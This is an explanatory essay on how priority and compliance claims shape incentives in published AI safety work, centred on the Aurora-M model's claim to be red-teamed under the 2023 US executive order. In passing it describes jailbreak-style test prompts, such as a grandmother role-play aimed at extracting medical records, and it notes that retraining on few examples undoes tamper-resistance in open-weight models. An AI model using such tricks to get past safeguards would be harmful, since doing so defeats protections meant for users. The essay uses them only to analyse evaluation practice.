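# How compliance and priority claims shape incentives in published AI safety work

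## What "first" and "compliant" claims assert

A priority claim is a published statement that its authors were the first to do something. A compliance claim is a published statement that an AI model, or its development, meets a law, order or standard. Developers of open AI models sometimes combine the two. The team behind Aurora-M, a multilingual language model, presented it as the first red-teamed according to the 2023 US executive order on AI. Other developers have advertised a "first fully EU AI Act compliant model", referring to the European Union's 2024 law on AI.

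Claims to be "first" or "compliant" reach many people who will never examine the model, including conference reviewers, reporters, funders, software buyers and civil servants. The credit these claims bring encourages careful work if the claims are based on it, but otherwise encourages developers to focus on appearances. Much of the evidence on which of these happens comes from outside AI, where researchers have studied claims to be first for longer.

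### Open-weight models and their safeguards

A language model is a program that generates text using billions of numerical parameters, or weights, which its developers set by training it on large amounts of data. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) calls a model open-weight if anyone can freely download its weights. The developer of a closed model runs it on its own servers and can filter requests, watch for misuse and repair the safeguards later. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it without these controls.

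People can tamper with an open-weight model by modifying it in ways that weaken its safeguards or add harmful abilities. Researchers have tried to make models resist tampering by making them "unlearn" dangerous material, but Bengio and colleagues report that retraining on fewer than 100 examples reversed this. A claim about an open-weight model on its release day may therefore not hold for the copies people use a month later.

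Two terms in these claims, "safety tuning" and "red-teaming", are easy to confuse. Safety tuning is further training that teaches a model to refuse or handle harmful requests. In one common version, developers train the model on people's ratings of its answers. Red-teaming is structured testing for a system's flaws and harmful behaviour. Testers might, for example, try to get a recipe for poison out of it. Red-teaming alone doesn't change the model, so a developer can truthfully call a model "red-teamed" even if the testers succeeded hundreds of times and nobody fixed anything.

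A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers, such as the share of 500 harmful requests that a model refuses. A single number makes models easy to rank, but it depends heavily on the test conditions. According to Bengio and colleagues, the success rate that developers report for prompt injection (inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards) has been falling, but attackers allowed ten attempts still succeed about half the time.

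Machine-learning researchers announce their work in preprints, conference papers and model cards. A preprint is a paper that its authors post online themselves, and its public date often determines who came first. A conference paper has passed review at a conference such as NeurIPS or ICLR, and conferences have the prestige in this field that journals have in others. A model card describes a model's intended uses, test results and known limits, and developers post it beside the download link. No outside reviewer has to approve a preprint or a model card, so a claim in either can circulate for months before anyone outside the team checks it.

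### What authors gain

Reviewers give the most direct reward for claiming to be first. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) combines the reviewer instructions of five machine-learning venues into one scoring guide that ranks novelty as the most important criterion. The guide also instructs reviewers to distrust authors' novelty claims and run at least five searches of their own.

Some assessors are now AI systems, and wording may sway them. In Kousha and Thelwall's (2026) *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, ChatGPT models graded journal articles from their titles and abstracts on the four-point scale of Britain's national research assessment. Abstracts with a phrase such as "the first time" or "a novel approach" scored about 0.1 points higher, though this may be because more novel work uses such phrases more often. Kousha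 and Thelwall also review experiments that are harder to explain this way. In one, researchers rewrote 120 conference submissions to sound bolder or more cautious about their novelty. AI reviewers generally scored the bolder versions higher, though the effect varied between models.

The press also rewards being first. A French study described in the online magazine Inverse found that journalists favoured whoever reported a discovery first and often failed to follow up when later work disproved it. The evidence on citations is thinner. Coronel (2020), in *On Publication Strategies. Another Advice to a Beginning Scientist*, writes that the first to publish a result can win lasting fame while the second only confirms it, but leaves open whether papers that claim to be first are cited more.

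It is also unclear whether such language wins funding. *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts* found at least one of 139 promotional adjectives in 72% of grant abstracts that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded in 1985, and in 97% by 2020. The sample included only successful applications, and unsuccessful ones may have used such language just as much.

A compliance claim appeals to other readers. A company choosing among free models wants to avoid legal trouble, so the word "compliant" may bring downloads. A regulator may think better of a developer who follows a rule before anyone enforces it.

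### The components of a claim

A combined claim has three components: the word "first", the qualifiers that narrow the field, and the standard that the authors cite.

Authors who call their work "first" assert that nobody did it before. One counterexample refutes this claim, and no search can fully prove it, since earlier work may be in another language or inside a company. *OpenNovelty* (2026) presents a tool that compares a paper's claimed contributions with earlier papers. It labels each comparison "can refute", "cannot refute" or "unclear", and has no "confirmed" label. Authors often add "to the best of our knowledge", which limits the claim to work they know about. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) describes the phrase as a hedge in case the idea is not completely new.

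To assess a compliance claim, a reader needs to know whether the standard contains a test that a model can fail, whether it applies to the developer, whether the team met all of it or only one clause, and who checked. "Red-teamed according to" a document is a weaker claim than "compliant with" it, because it describes what the team did but not how the model performed.

Qualifiers such as "open", "multilingual" or "human-reviewed" narrow a claim quickly, as an invented case shows. Suppose developers have already released 400 open models with safety tuning, and a new team releases an unremarkable one named Heron. Suppose too that one in five of the earlier models has any given feature the team might mention, independently of the others.

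| Claim for Heron | Earlier models expected to fit |
|---|---|
| First open safety-tuned model | 400 |
| ... that is multilingual | 80 |
| ... with human-reviewed test prompts | 16 |
| ... including medical questions | about 3 |
| ... red-teamed according to a national guideline | fewer than 1 |

After *k* qualifiers, the expected number of rivals is 400 × (1/5)^*k*. With four qualifiers that is 0.64, and the chance that no earlier model fits is (1 − 1/625)^400, or about 53%. A fifth qualifier raises the chance to about 88%. A real team would have better odds because it knows its own model and can choose its rare features, adding qualifiers until no rival fits. A recent standard is an especially strong qualifier because nobody can have followed a guideline before it was issued. Heron's claim would be true, but a reader would learn almost nothing from it about whether Heron is safe.

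Narrowing a "first" claim can be honest and useful. The first team to red-team a model in Swahili would have done something for Swahili speakers, and readers could see from the qualifier what was new. In research on scientific hype, *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025), an analysis of 17 million abstracts, claims to be "the first that we are aware of" to combine large scale, every academic discipline and the interaction between hype and AI use. It could not have claimed to be first on scale alone, because it cites an earlier study of 25 million abstracts, all from the biomedical database PubMed.

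A narrower claim can also be wrong. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RINI*, had AI models write research proposals after showing them a paper that had already established the central idea. In 175 usable proposals, the models acknowledged the paper's relevance 137 times but correctly credited it with the idea only 61 times. In 71 proposals they claimed some other novelty, but the same paper already covered 37 of those fallback claims. The experiment did not include human authors, who might do better.

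### How often papers claim to be first

*Self-promotion and the need to be first in science* (2021), the largest count of "first" claims, searched the titles and abstracts of 742,993 articles in ecology and environmental biology for "the first". After screening, it counted 42,585 claims of novelty, equal to 5.7% of articles. The rate rose by about one percentage point every five years between 1975 and 2019 and was higher in lower-ranked journals. The early part of that trend is unreliable. In the 100 top-ranked journals, the search found only one instance before 1990, among 51,227 articles, probably because the database holds few abstracts from those years.

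Counts in medicine vary with what the researchers looked for. Coronel found the bare word "first" in about 8% of PubMed items, but that figure includes phrases like "first child". In ecology, more than four in ten uses of "the first" were similarly unrelated to priority claims. Clarke, Chalmers and colleagues (2024), in *Reports of randomised control trials*, read 175 trial reports from five leading medical journals, sampled over 25 years, and found 21 (12%) whose discussion sections contained a claim to be the first trial on the topic. Kousha and Thelwall searched 98,820 abstracts from all fields for 282 phrases about novelty of any kind and found them in 17.5%.

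Promotional wording in general has also grown. *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications* tracked 139 adjectives in 2.4 million abstracts of NIH-funded papers from 1985 to 2020. All but six became more frequent, and "novel" rose by 803%. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) found that sensational words in NeurIPS abstracts also became more frequent, rising from 1.10 per hundred words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024, a faster increase than in preprints from other fields. Word lists are an imprecise measure of hype, though. "Diverse" was among the fastest-growing adjectives in the NIH-funded papers, and some of that growth surely reflects new subject matter.

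Novelty claims carry some information about how novel a paper is. *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers* (2026) reports that papers with higher measured novelty give more of their introductions to novelty claims, and that the relationship is significant for claims about theory and results.

Editors strongly influence how often authors claim to be first. *Prevalence of the Statement "to Our Knowledge" and Similar Paraphrases* (Di Girolamo, Meursinge Reynders and Di Girolamo) found "to our knowledge" or a variant in 21.7% of articles that six leading medical journals published between 2020 and 2024. The rate was 48.4% in *PLOS Medicine* and 1.3% in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, a gap that differences in originality can't easily explain. When two veterinary journals began advising authors to search the literature instead of using the phrase, its frequency there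 fell from 37.4% to 7.6%. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* now tells authors to leave out priority claims.

### How often the claims are false

No published study appears to report how often "first" claims are wrong, in medicine or in AI. Coronel noted in 2020 that whether such claims are justified "remains to be determined". Clarke and colleagues counted the claims but did not check whether they were true.

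The nearest thing to a check on "first" claims is a study of what medical trials cite. *A systematic examination of the citation of prior research* (Robinson and Goodman, 2011) used 227 meta-analyses, which pool the results of trials on the same question, to identify each trial's predecessors. Of 1,101 trials with at least five predecessors, 254 cited none of them and another 257 cited only one. In a university press release that Medical Xpress carried as *Clinical trials cited for ignoring previous relevant research* (2011), Robinson said that several of the papers claimed to be first although many trials had come before, but gave no number. Robinson also said that journals' preference for novelty gives authors a motive to leave predecessors out. Someone could use the same design to count the trials that wrongly claimed to be first, but qualifiers would complicate the count, because a trial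 with many predecessors may still be the first in children or at a higher dose.

Checking a priority claim can take little effort. Summers and Kaminski (2002), in *Citation Etiquette in Biomedical Publications*, describe a 1989 report of a ruptured spleen in a patient taking the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase. The report described the case as the first "to our knowledge", but other doctors had published such a case twelve years earlier, and a database search for the drug and the injury found it.

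A claim to be first can also be true when the result is false. WGBH's *Reports of medical breakthroughs often don't prove out* (2017) describes an analysis of 53 studies that were the first to report some phenomenon and that newspapers had covered. Later research contradicted two-thirds of them.

### Three views of what the claims reward

One view is that rewarding firsts improves safety work, because credit draws developers to problems nobody has tackled. Another is that compliance claims become box-ticking, because developers can appear to follow a rule without changing the conduct it targets. A third is that readers should trust a claim only to the extent that a careless developer would have found it hard to fake.

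## One claim in full: Aurora-M and the US executive order

Aurora-M is a good case for testing these views because its developers published their scoring method, their reading of the executive order and most of their safety data. The title of *AURORA-M* (Nakamura, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) includes the claim to be first. A reader who sees only the title may assume that the order contained a test and that it applied to this model.

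### The model and its safety data

The developers included volunteers from universities and industry, and the firm Ontocord.AI supported the project. They started with StarCoderPlus, an open model built mainly for programming, and trained it on a further 435 billion tokens (words and word fragments). This brought the model's total training to about 2 trillion tokens. Aurora-M has 15.5 billion parameters and handles English, Finnish, Hindi, Japanese, Vietnamese and computer code.

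The extra training had two stages. The first used 377 billion tokens, largely web text. The second used 58 billion, with more code and better examples of instructions and answers, and it included a new safety dataset that the team named the Biden-Harris Redteam Dataset. According to the paper, this contains about 5,000 pairs, each made up of an instruction and a suitable response. The pairs cover six areas that the team took from the order:

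- harm to oneself or others
- cyber-attacks
- chemical, nuclear, biological and radiological risks
- illegal acts
- violations of privacy or rights
- attempts to get around a model's safeguards

In *Aurora-M Redteam Dataset*, the card posted with the data, Nakamura, Mishra and colleagues (2025) explain how they made the pairs. They chose roughly 4,000 instructions from about 170,000 that the AI company Anthropic had published for research on harmlessness, and generated others from templates. OpenAI's GPT-4 drafted responses, an early version of Aurora-M rephrased and extended some of them, and people edited the results into refusals with explanations. Some pairs teach the model when not to refuse. For example, a question about making a bomb in the video game Minecraft can have a harmless answer.

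The paper's abstract describes the safety instructions as "human-reviewed". The card and the paper show that the depth of review varied.

| Part of the dataset | Pairs | Human checking |
|---|---|---|
| General safety | 3,997 | Inspection and partly automatic filtering; GPT-4 wrote most responses |
| Crime, bias, privacy and hacking | 565 | Review and editing |
| Concerns specific to the order | 362 | Review |
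| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 1,080 | Spot checks and minor edits |
| Local laws and culture | 157 | Review and editing |

These parts add up to 6,161 pairs, although the second reuses prompts from the first. The three parts that the team describes without qualification as reviewed contain 1,084 pairs, or about 18% of the total. The team only spot-checked the part on weapons of mass destruction, because most of its responses were simple refusals. This was a sensible use of volunteers' time, but many readers would expect "human-reviewed" to mean more than spot-checking.

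*Aurora-M* (Mishra, Nakamura and colleagues, 2024), a blog post, describes the three versions of the model that the team released. Only one had the safety tuning. The others were a base model from the first training stage and a version of it tuned to follow ordinary instructions. Researchers often want a base model to build on, so releasing one is not careless in itself. But anyone who wanted Aurora-M without its safeguards could download one of the other versions instead of tampering with the safety-tuned one.

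### How the team measured safety

For its own test, the team wrote 40 prompts in English with help from GPT-4 and translated them into six other languages, for a total of 280. The prompts fall into seven categories: privacy, misinformation, promotion of harm, malware, weapons of mass destruction, illegal acts and cyber-attacks. Some use tricks to get past a model's safeguards. For example, one asks the model to play a grandmother telling a story in which an AI breaks into a hospital's network to steal a film star's medical records.

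Four volunteers rated the answers. A harmful answer received −2 points, a harmless but unhelpful one 1 point, and a helpful and harmless one 2 points. The team then divided the total by the highest possible total and called the result the CARP score. If a model gives *a* answers of the best kind, *b* of the middle kind and *c* of the worst kind, its score is

CARP = (2*a* + *b* − 2*c*) / 2(*a* + *b* + *c*)

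Suppose a model answers ten prompts, and raters judge six answers helpful and harmless, three harmless but unhelpful, and one harmful. The model scores (12 + 3 − 2)/20, or 65%.

A model that refuses everything scores 50%, because each refusal earns one point out of two. This is better than tests that count only refusals, where the same useless model would get full marks. But a model that answers 30 of 40 prompts well and 10 harmfully also scores 50%, or (60 − 20)/80, so a buyer can't tell from the score alone which of the two they are getting. The score also gives every harmful answer the same weight, so a model loses as many points for advice on evading tax as for advice on making a nerve agent.

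Nakamura and colleagues report that the safety-tuned version had higher CARP scores than the base model and gave fewer harmful answers on DangerousQA, an existing set of harmful questions. Although the safety data was mostly in English, scores improved in other languages too. If this effect is robust, a team with few Finnish or Hindi reviewers could still make its model safer for people who speak those languages.

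The team also named privacy, cyber-attacks, and technology with both peaceful and weapons uses as categories that more training could improve. The last two are central to the order, which lists weapons of mass destruction and cyber-attacks first among the dangers from powerful models.

These results warrant caution because the raters were all authors of the paper, and one had also helped edit the training responses. People who grade their own model may be unintentionally lenient, especially when deciding whether a vague answer counts as harmful.

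The test is also small. Its 40 prompts cover seven categories, an average of fewer than six each. Translation raises this to about 40 answers per category, but those answers are not independent. If a model switched from refusing one prompt to answering it harmfully in all seven languages, it would lose 21 of a possible 80 points in that category, a drop of 26 percentage points.

Nor does the comparison isolate the safety data. The safety charts compare the base model with the version that went through the whole second stage, including its general instructions, mathematics problems and translations. Even at 500 tokens per pair, 5,000 safety pairs would make up less than one part in 20,000 of that stage, unless the team repeated them. A small safety set can still have a large effect, but some of the improvement may have come from a general gain in following instructions. The cross-language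 result has the same weakness, since the second stage also included translated and Hindi-English material. Training a copy of the model on the same second stage without the safety pairs would have separated the two effects. (Whether safety scores in general simply track a model's ability is a wider problem.)

Outsiders can't easily repeat the test. The team published the training pairs but held back the 280 test prompts, offering them to open-source red-teaming researchers on request. Developers have a good reason to keep test prompts private, because other teams could train on them and inflate their scores. But this means most readers have to take the CARP results on trust.

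### What the order required

President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Its official text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), defines AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system" and says that dedicated teams using adversarial methods most often do this work. The definition doesn't set a minimum number of prompts, required topics or a pass mark, so almost any organised attempt to find faults would fit it.

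By this definition, only the tests of Aurora-M were red-teaming, whereas most of the effort that the paper describes went into the training pairs. In the *Aurora-M Redteam Dataset* card, the team uses the term more broadly than the order does, to mean a cycle of evaluation, improvement and re-evaluation. That cycle is arguably more useful than testing alone.

The order's main duties for developers applied to "dual-use foundation models". Such a model had to contain "at least tens of billions of parameters" and perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performed well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Aurora-M's 15.5 billion parameters are close to that vague threshold. The model is less likely to have met the second condition. The team wrote that it did not believe a model this small could pose the more novel threats, such as copying itself.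 Safety tuning did not change a model's status, because the order covered dangerous models even if their developers had added safeguards.

A more precise limit used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model. Until the Secretary of Commerce set other conditions, the reporting rules applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. For Aurora-M this gives

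6 × 15.5 billion × 2 trillion ≈ 1.9 × 10^23

which is more than 500 times below the threshold. The team's own share of the training, 435 billion tokens, comes to about 4 × 10^22 operations, roughly 2,500 times below it. To reach 10^26 operations, a model of this size would need more than 1,000 trillion training tokens. The order also had a lower threshold of 10^23, which Aurora-M slightly exceeded, but it applied only to models trained primarily on biological sequences such as DNA.

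Developers above the threshold had to report to the government, among other things, how their models performed in red-team tests. Those tests were to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that develops technical standards. The order gave NIST 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to produce the guidance. The Aurora-M paper appeared in March, four months before the deadline, so there was no official method to follow.

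In the meantime, companies covered by the rules had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on four topics: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. A company with poor results could comply by reporting them. Aurora-M's test categories included weapons and cyber-attacks but not self-replication, though the training data contained refusals to explain how the model could copy itself. Influencing events had no clear counterpart.

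The order therefore almost certainly required nothing of Aurora-M's developers. Much of it did not concern private developers. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, classifies the order as applying mainly to the government.

The developers explained most of this themselves in the dataset card. They noted that NIST had not issued specific guidelines, that reporting was required only for dual-use models, and that it was "unclear" whether Aurora-M was one. They had done the red-teaming "as an exercise" with the order's concerns in mind. The title makes a much stronger claim than this, and the blog post went further still by referring to the order's "requirements". Someone who read the card would understand the work accurately, but most people who see the title never read the card.

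The missing guidance also affected what the team taught the model. For questions about technology with both peaceful and military uses, the team chose to have Aurora-M give a warning and then high-level information. One training response to a question about building centrifuges for separating isotopes mentions their medical uses, warns about nuclear weapons and then lists generic engineering steps. The team wrote that this policy might change once the government gave more guidance. Another developer could have trained a model to refuse such questions, and both could have said they had followed the order.

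### The case for the work

The team made Aurora-M safer although no rule required it to. It quoted the clauses of the order that it relied on, so a lawyer could dispute its reading. It also released the training pairs, which other developers can reuse, correct or criticise. The comparison in this section is possible only because the team published this material, and a team that had published nothing beyond the same title would have been harder to fault.

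Some of the pairs fill gaps in earlier data. For instance, the reviewers found that Anthropic's prompts had too few examples of caste prejudice and added questions about Dalits and Sudras, groups that face such prejudice in India. They also included harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, to reduce excessive refusals.

Nakamura and colleagues also acknowledged that they had used "a U.S. centric standard" for a model meant for speakers of several languages, and they called for red-teaming under the laws of more than one country. In the dataset card, the team wrote that "just because we are first, does not mean we are right" and invited debate about the values in such data.

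How much risk this work removed is less clear. People who used the safety-tuned version probably received fewer harmful answers. The tuning must have had little effect on people determined to misuse the model, given the two untuned versions and the team's doubts that the model could pose the more novel threats. Other developers can still benefit from the dataset, but its page showed only 44 downloads in one month after the order ended.

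### Was Aurora-M first?

The answer depends on which version of the claim one tests.

| Where the claim appeared | What Aurora-M was the first to be | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Blog post | An open-source model red-teamed according to the order's requirements | An earlier open model in any language, tested the same way |
| Paper's title | An open-source multilingual model red-teamed according to the order | An earlier open multilingual model, tested the same way |
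| Paper's abstract | An open-source multilingual model fine-tuned on human-reviewed safety instructions | An earlier open multilingual model with such tuning, whether or not its developers used the order |

Only the blog post has the hedge "to our knowledge". The title's claim is the safest of the three. Nobody could have followed the order before October 2023, so any rival had about five months to appear, and its developers would have had to cite the same US document. The title may well be true, but mainly because so few teams could have competed for it. The invented Heron model illustrated this effect of a recent standard.

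The abstract's claim is more substantial and easier to refute, since it does not depend on the order and models from earlier years count. Nakamura and colleagues cite one obvious candidate, Aya, an open multilingual instruction-tuned model described in a February 2024 paper. If Aya's developers had also given it safety tuning, Aurora-M was not the first safety-tuned model of its kind. To refute the abstract, though, Aya's safety instructions would also have to count as "human-reviewed". That test is loose, since the review of Aurora-M's own data ranged from editing responses to spot checks. More earlier models may qualify if spot checks are enough, but much of Aurora-M's dataset would also fail if every response needs a human editor.

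It is also unclear whether Aurora-M came before Aya. According to Mishra and colleagues, the team "quietly released" a preview of Aurora-M on 24 January 2024, before the Aya paper, but they do not say whether the preview included the safety tuning. If it did, Aurora-M may have preceded Aya by a few weeks. If not, the relevant date is in March, when Aya was already public.

Other predecessors show how much the claim depends on the word "multilingual." The team credits the 2023 paper on Llama 2, Meta's family of open-weight models, with the safety technique it adapted for its own data. Llama 2 was trained mostly in English, so it would not usually count as multilingual. Yet when Nakamura and colleagues tested the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 in Japanese, it averaged 39.6, against 36.9 for Aurora-M. The dataset card also names SeaLLMs, a set of models for Southeast Asian languages, as an inspiration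 for training a model to respect local customs and laws. Neither example refutes the claim in the title, but both show that the team was usefully extending existing work to new languages and a new document, and "first" describes the value of that work poorly.

At least one news outlet repeated the claim without checking or hedging it. In April 2024, the online AI publication Synced (2024) wrote that Aurora-M "becomes the first open-source multilingual LLM" with this kind of safety tuning. Its wording closely followed the paper's introduction.

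### After publication

By December 2024 the team had revised the paper and replaced the claim in its title with "Open Source Continual Pre-training for Multilingual Language and Code". In the abstract, the team still called Aurora-M the first open-source multilingual model fine-tuned on human-reviewed safety instructions. *Aurora-M* (Nakamura, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) appeared under the new title, with the claim to be first still in its abstract, in the January 2025 proceedings of COLING, a computational linguistics conference.

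Another executive order rescinded Biden's that same month, on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after he signed it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Buyers could no longer treat the claim as a sign that Aurora-M was ready for a rule in force, though the revocation changed neither the model's safety nor who had been first. The team has since added a notice in capital letters to the top of the dataset card saying that the order no longer applies.

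## The case for rewarding whoever is first

The Aurora-M team did safety work that no rule required and published most of it. Giving credit for being first may be a good way to encourage more work like this. The best arguments for that view come from sociologists, economists and philosophers who have studied the priority rule, the scientific custom of giving most of the credit for a result to whoever publishes it first.

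### Why scientists care about being first

In *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957), the sociologist Robert Merton asked why otherwise dignified scientists fight so bitterly over who made a discovery. He answered that scientists are expected to do original work and are rewarded for it with recognition. Once they publish a discovery, anyone can use it, and all they keep is what Merton called "the recognition by others of the scientist's distinctive part" in the result (quoted in Stein's *Week 5*, lecture slides on the economics of science). This recognition can be a prize, membership of an academy or a law of nature named after the scientist. Scientists feel robbed when it goes to someone who made the discovery after them.

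Merton also thought that rewarding whoever is first encouraged abuses. Some scientists hid their work so that nobody could overtake them, reported only the data that suited their hypothesis or falsely accused rivals of plagiarism. A few stole ideas, and in rare cases scientists invented data. Merton blamed the gap between how highly science values originality and how hard it is to achieve. If he is right, exaggerated "firsts" should be most tempting to people who struggle to produce striking results. The higher rate of "first" claims in lower-ranked ecology journals fits this, although editors there may be less strict about wording.

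The reward for being first can be smaller than scientists believe. Stein describes a study of biologists who were racing, often without knowing it, to publish the structure of the same protein. The winners' papers averaged 28.9 citations, and the papers of teams beaten to publication averaged 24.3. Winners thus received 54% of the two papers' combined citations, but scientists in a survey expected them to receive 70%. This partly supports the case for the priority rule, because a modest reward seems to motivate people as if it were a large one. Overestimating the reward may also make them rush and lower the quality of their work.

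### Paying for results when nobody can see effort

In *Toward a new economics of science*, the economists Dasgupta and David (1994) explain why a funder might want to reward whoever is first. Outsiders cannot observe how hard a researcher works, and someone who finds nothing in three years may have been lazy or unlucky. Paying by the hour rewards looking busy, so it makes sense to pay for results.

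A result is of little use to others if the researcher keeps it secret. The priority rule credits the first person to disclose a result, so researchers have a reason both to work hard and to publish soon. It also spares the funder from deciding whether a second claimant made the discovery independently or read about it.

A company that profits from a discovery has an incentive to keep it secret. Dasgupta and David (1985), in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*, contrast scientists, who add to a stock of knowledge that everyone can use, with technologists, who want private income from what they find. Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) draw a similar line and describe priority as what motivates scientists to disclose their findings. AI developers fall on both sides of this line. A firm may prefer to keep a good safety dataset to itself, and public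 credit gives it at least one reason to release the data.

Philosophers disagree about whether the priority rule alone gives scientists enough incentive to share their results. Michael Strevens argued that scientists who want as much credit as possible would not share unless something like a social contract bound them to. Heesen (2017), in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, replied with a game-theoretic model in which the priority rule is enough.

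The economists' argument is weaker for safety claims, partly because developers can often claim a first without disclosing much. In the protein races, major journals required scientists to deposit their structural data in a public database before publication, so nobody could take the credit and keep the data. No such rule covers preprints or model cards. The Aurora-M team chose to release its training pairs, and it withheld its test prompts without losing its claim to be first.

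The term "red-teamed" describes effort. Dasgupta and David argue for paying for results because outsiders can't see effort, and a reader who learns that a team red-teamed its model can't tell whether the testers spent an afternoon on it or six months. Their argument is therefore a stronger case for crediting the first public set of safety data in Hindi, which anyone can download and inspect, than for crediting the first model that somebody tested in a certain way.

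### Spreading researchers over several methods

Credit may also improve the choice of what to work on. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines a group of chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray images, or they can guess at the structure and build models. Everyone agrees that X-rays offer the better chance, so every chemist uses them. But only model-building could have worked, and the problem remains unsolved. Each chemist chose sensibly, but the group would have done better if some of them had built models in case X-rays failed.

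Kitcher imagines chemists who care only about winning a prize. Some notice that the X-ray laboratories are crowded and that they would have fewer rivals if they built models, so they switch. Their selfishness makes the whole group more likely to succeed.

Kitcher's historical examples include continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no available force could move a continent. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory anyway, and Kitcher thinks geology was better off for it, even if du Toit's choice was unreasonable on the evidence of the time.

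A worked example shows how credit can produce such a split. Suppose ten researchers want to solve one problem and can choose between two methods. If *n* people work on Method A, it succeeds with probability 0.7(1 − 0.5^*n*). For Method B the probability is 0.4(1 − 0.5^*n*). Each extra person halves the remaining distance to the method's ceiling, which is 70% for A and 40% for B. The methods succeed or fail independently, so the chance that at least one works is

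1 − (1 − chance for A)(1 − chance for B)

Suppose also that everyone using a successful method is equally likely to get the credit for it. Each person's expected credit is then the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it.

| People on A | People on B | At least one method works | Expected credit per person on A | Expected credit per person on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 69.9% | 7.0% | none |
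| 9 | 1 | 75.9% | 7.8% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 2 | 78.8% | 8.7% | 15.0% |
| 7 | 3 | 80.1% | 9.9% | 11.7% |
| 6 | 4 | 80.6% | 11.5% | 9.4% |
| 5 | 5 | 80.3% | 13.6% | 7.8% |

If all ten people pick method A, the better one, the group has a 70% chance of success. The tenth person adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to that chance, but would raise it by six points by moving to method B. The best split is six people on A and four on B, which gives an 81% chance.

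People who seek credit end up very close to the best split. When all ten are on A, each expects 7% of a prize, and the first to leave for B expects 20%. Others follow until seven remain on A and three are on B. Switching would then lower anyone's expected share, from 9.9% to 9.4% for someone on A and from 11.7% to 8.7% for someone on B, so nobody moves. The group has an 80% chance of success, less than one percentage point below the best split, without anyone directing it.

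Kitcher simplified the algebra by assuming that the two methods never both succeed. The example allows both to succeed, and the table gives full credit for each success. A strict priority rule would credit only the earlier success, but if a coin toss decides which came first, the researchers still split 7 and 3. The split comes from researchers avoiding crowded methods, so the example supports rewarding success in general but gives no special support to rewarding only whoever is first.

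In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) treats any system of scientific rewards as a way of allocating researchers among research programmes for the benefit of society. He argues that the priority rule does this especially well when any success after the first adds little. Once one team has worked out the structure of a molecule, society gains little from a second team's identical answer, so there is little point in drawing people into work that would only duplicate the first team's result.

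The same reasoning could apply to AI safety. If every team took the most familiar approach and trained its models to refuse harmful requests, nobody would be looking for safeguards that survive tampering. A large reward for the first team to find one might persuade a few researchers to try.

### Where the division of labour fails

Credit does not always spread researchers across methods so well. Kitcher considers methods that achieve little until enough people work on them. Suppose each method reaches its highest chance of success with four people, and that under one of Kitcher's formulas a lone researcher on Method B has only about a 6% chance of earning the credit. Each of the ten people on Method A has a 7% chance, so nobody leaves. Two people who moved together would have a 20% chance between them, or 10% each, and a third would then gain by joining them. Kitcher concludes that laboratory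 directors who can move a whole team at once may help science, even though their power over junior colleagues looks undesirable in other ways.

In *Herding and the quest for credit*, Strevens (2013) also examines how far the priority rule may fail to stop too many researchers from ending up in one programme. Heesen's *The credit incentive to be a maverick* models scientists who must trade off a project's impact, chance of success and speed. In that model, scientists who rationally maximise credit do not form especially effective communities. The benefit in the worked example therefore depends on assumptions that may not hold in a given field.

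For claims like Aurora-M's, the most doubtful assumption is that everyone is trying to solve the same problem. Kitcher's chemists all want to find the structure of one molecule and can recognise a correct answer. A developer who writes a priority claim can choose the problem after finishing the work. The team behind the invented Heron model was in effect first to solve a problem that nobody else was working on.

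The option of inventing a first can draw teams away from the shared problem. In the stable split of 7 and 3, no team expects more than 11.7% of the prize. If readers gave an invented first just 12.5% of the credit they give a real solution, any of the ten teams would gain by leaving to invent one. Teams would then spread out over different labels, and fewer would work on the hard problem. Reviewers and journalists can prevent this by giving little credit to firsts that depend on arbitrary qualifiers.

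### What a first gives other developers

A team that does something first can make it easier for everyone else. Later teams can use its dataset instead of writing their own, and can copy or improve its methods. The first team may also create a norm, because once one open model comes with safety tests in Hindi, users can ask why the next one doesn't.

Aurora-M is itself an example of this kind of copying. It used data from Anthropic and ideas from Llama 2 and SeaLLMs. A volunteer project would have struggled to produce all of this from scratch. There is less evidence that others have built on Aurora-M. Its dataset has few downloads, which suggests modest use, though downloads don't count anyone who borrowed the idea without the data.

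The Aurora-M team reused data and methods, and it could have done so whether or not anyone had claimed to be first. A priority claim helps later developers only if someone published because they could make the claim, or if the claim helped others find the work.

Public claims can also invite checking. Outsiders have nothing to dispute when a developer tests a model quietly, but a claim to be first gives rivals a motive to look for an earlier example, because a false claim takes credit from whoever really was first. In this respect, the bitter disputes that interested Merton help enforce honest claims without anyone having to fund the enforcement.

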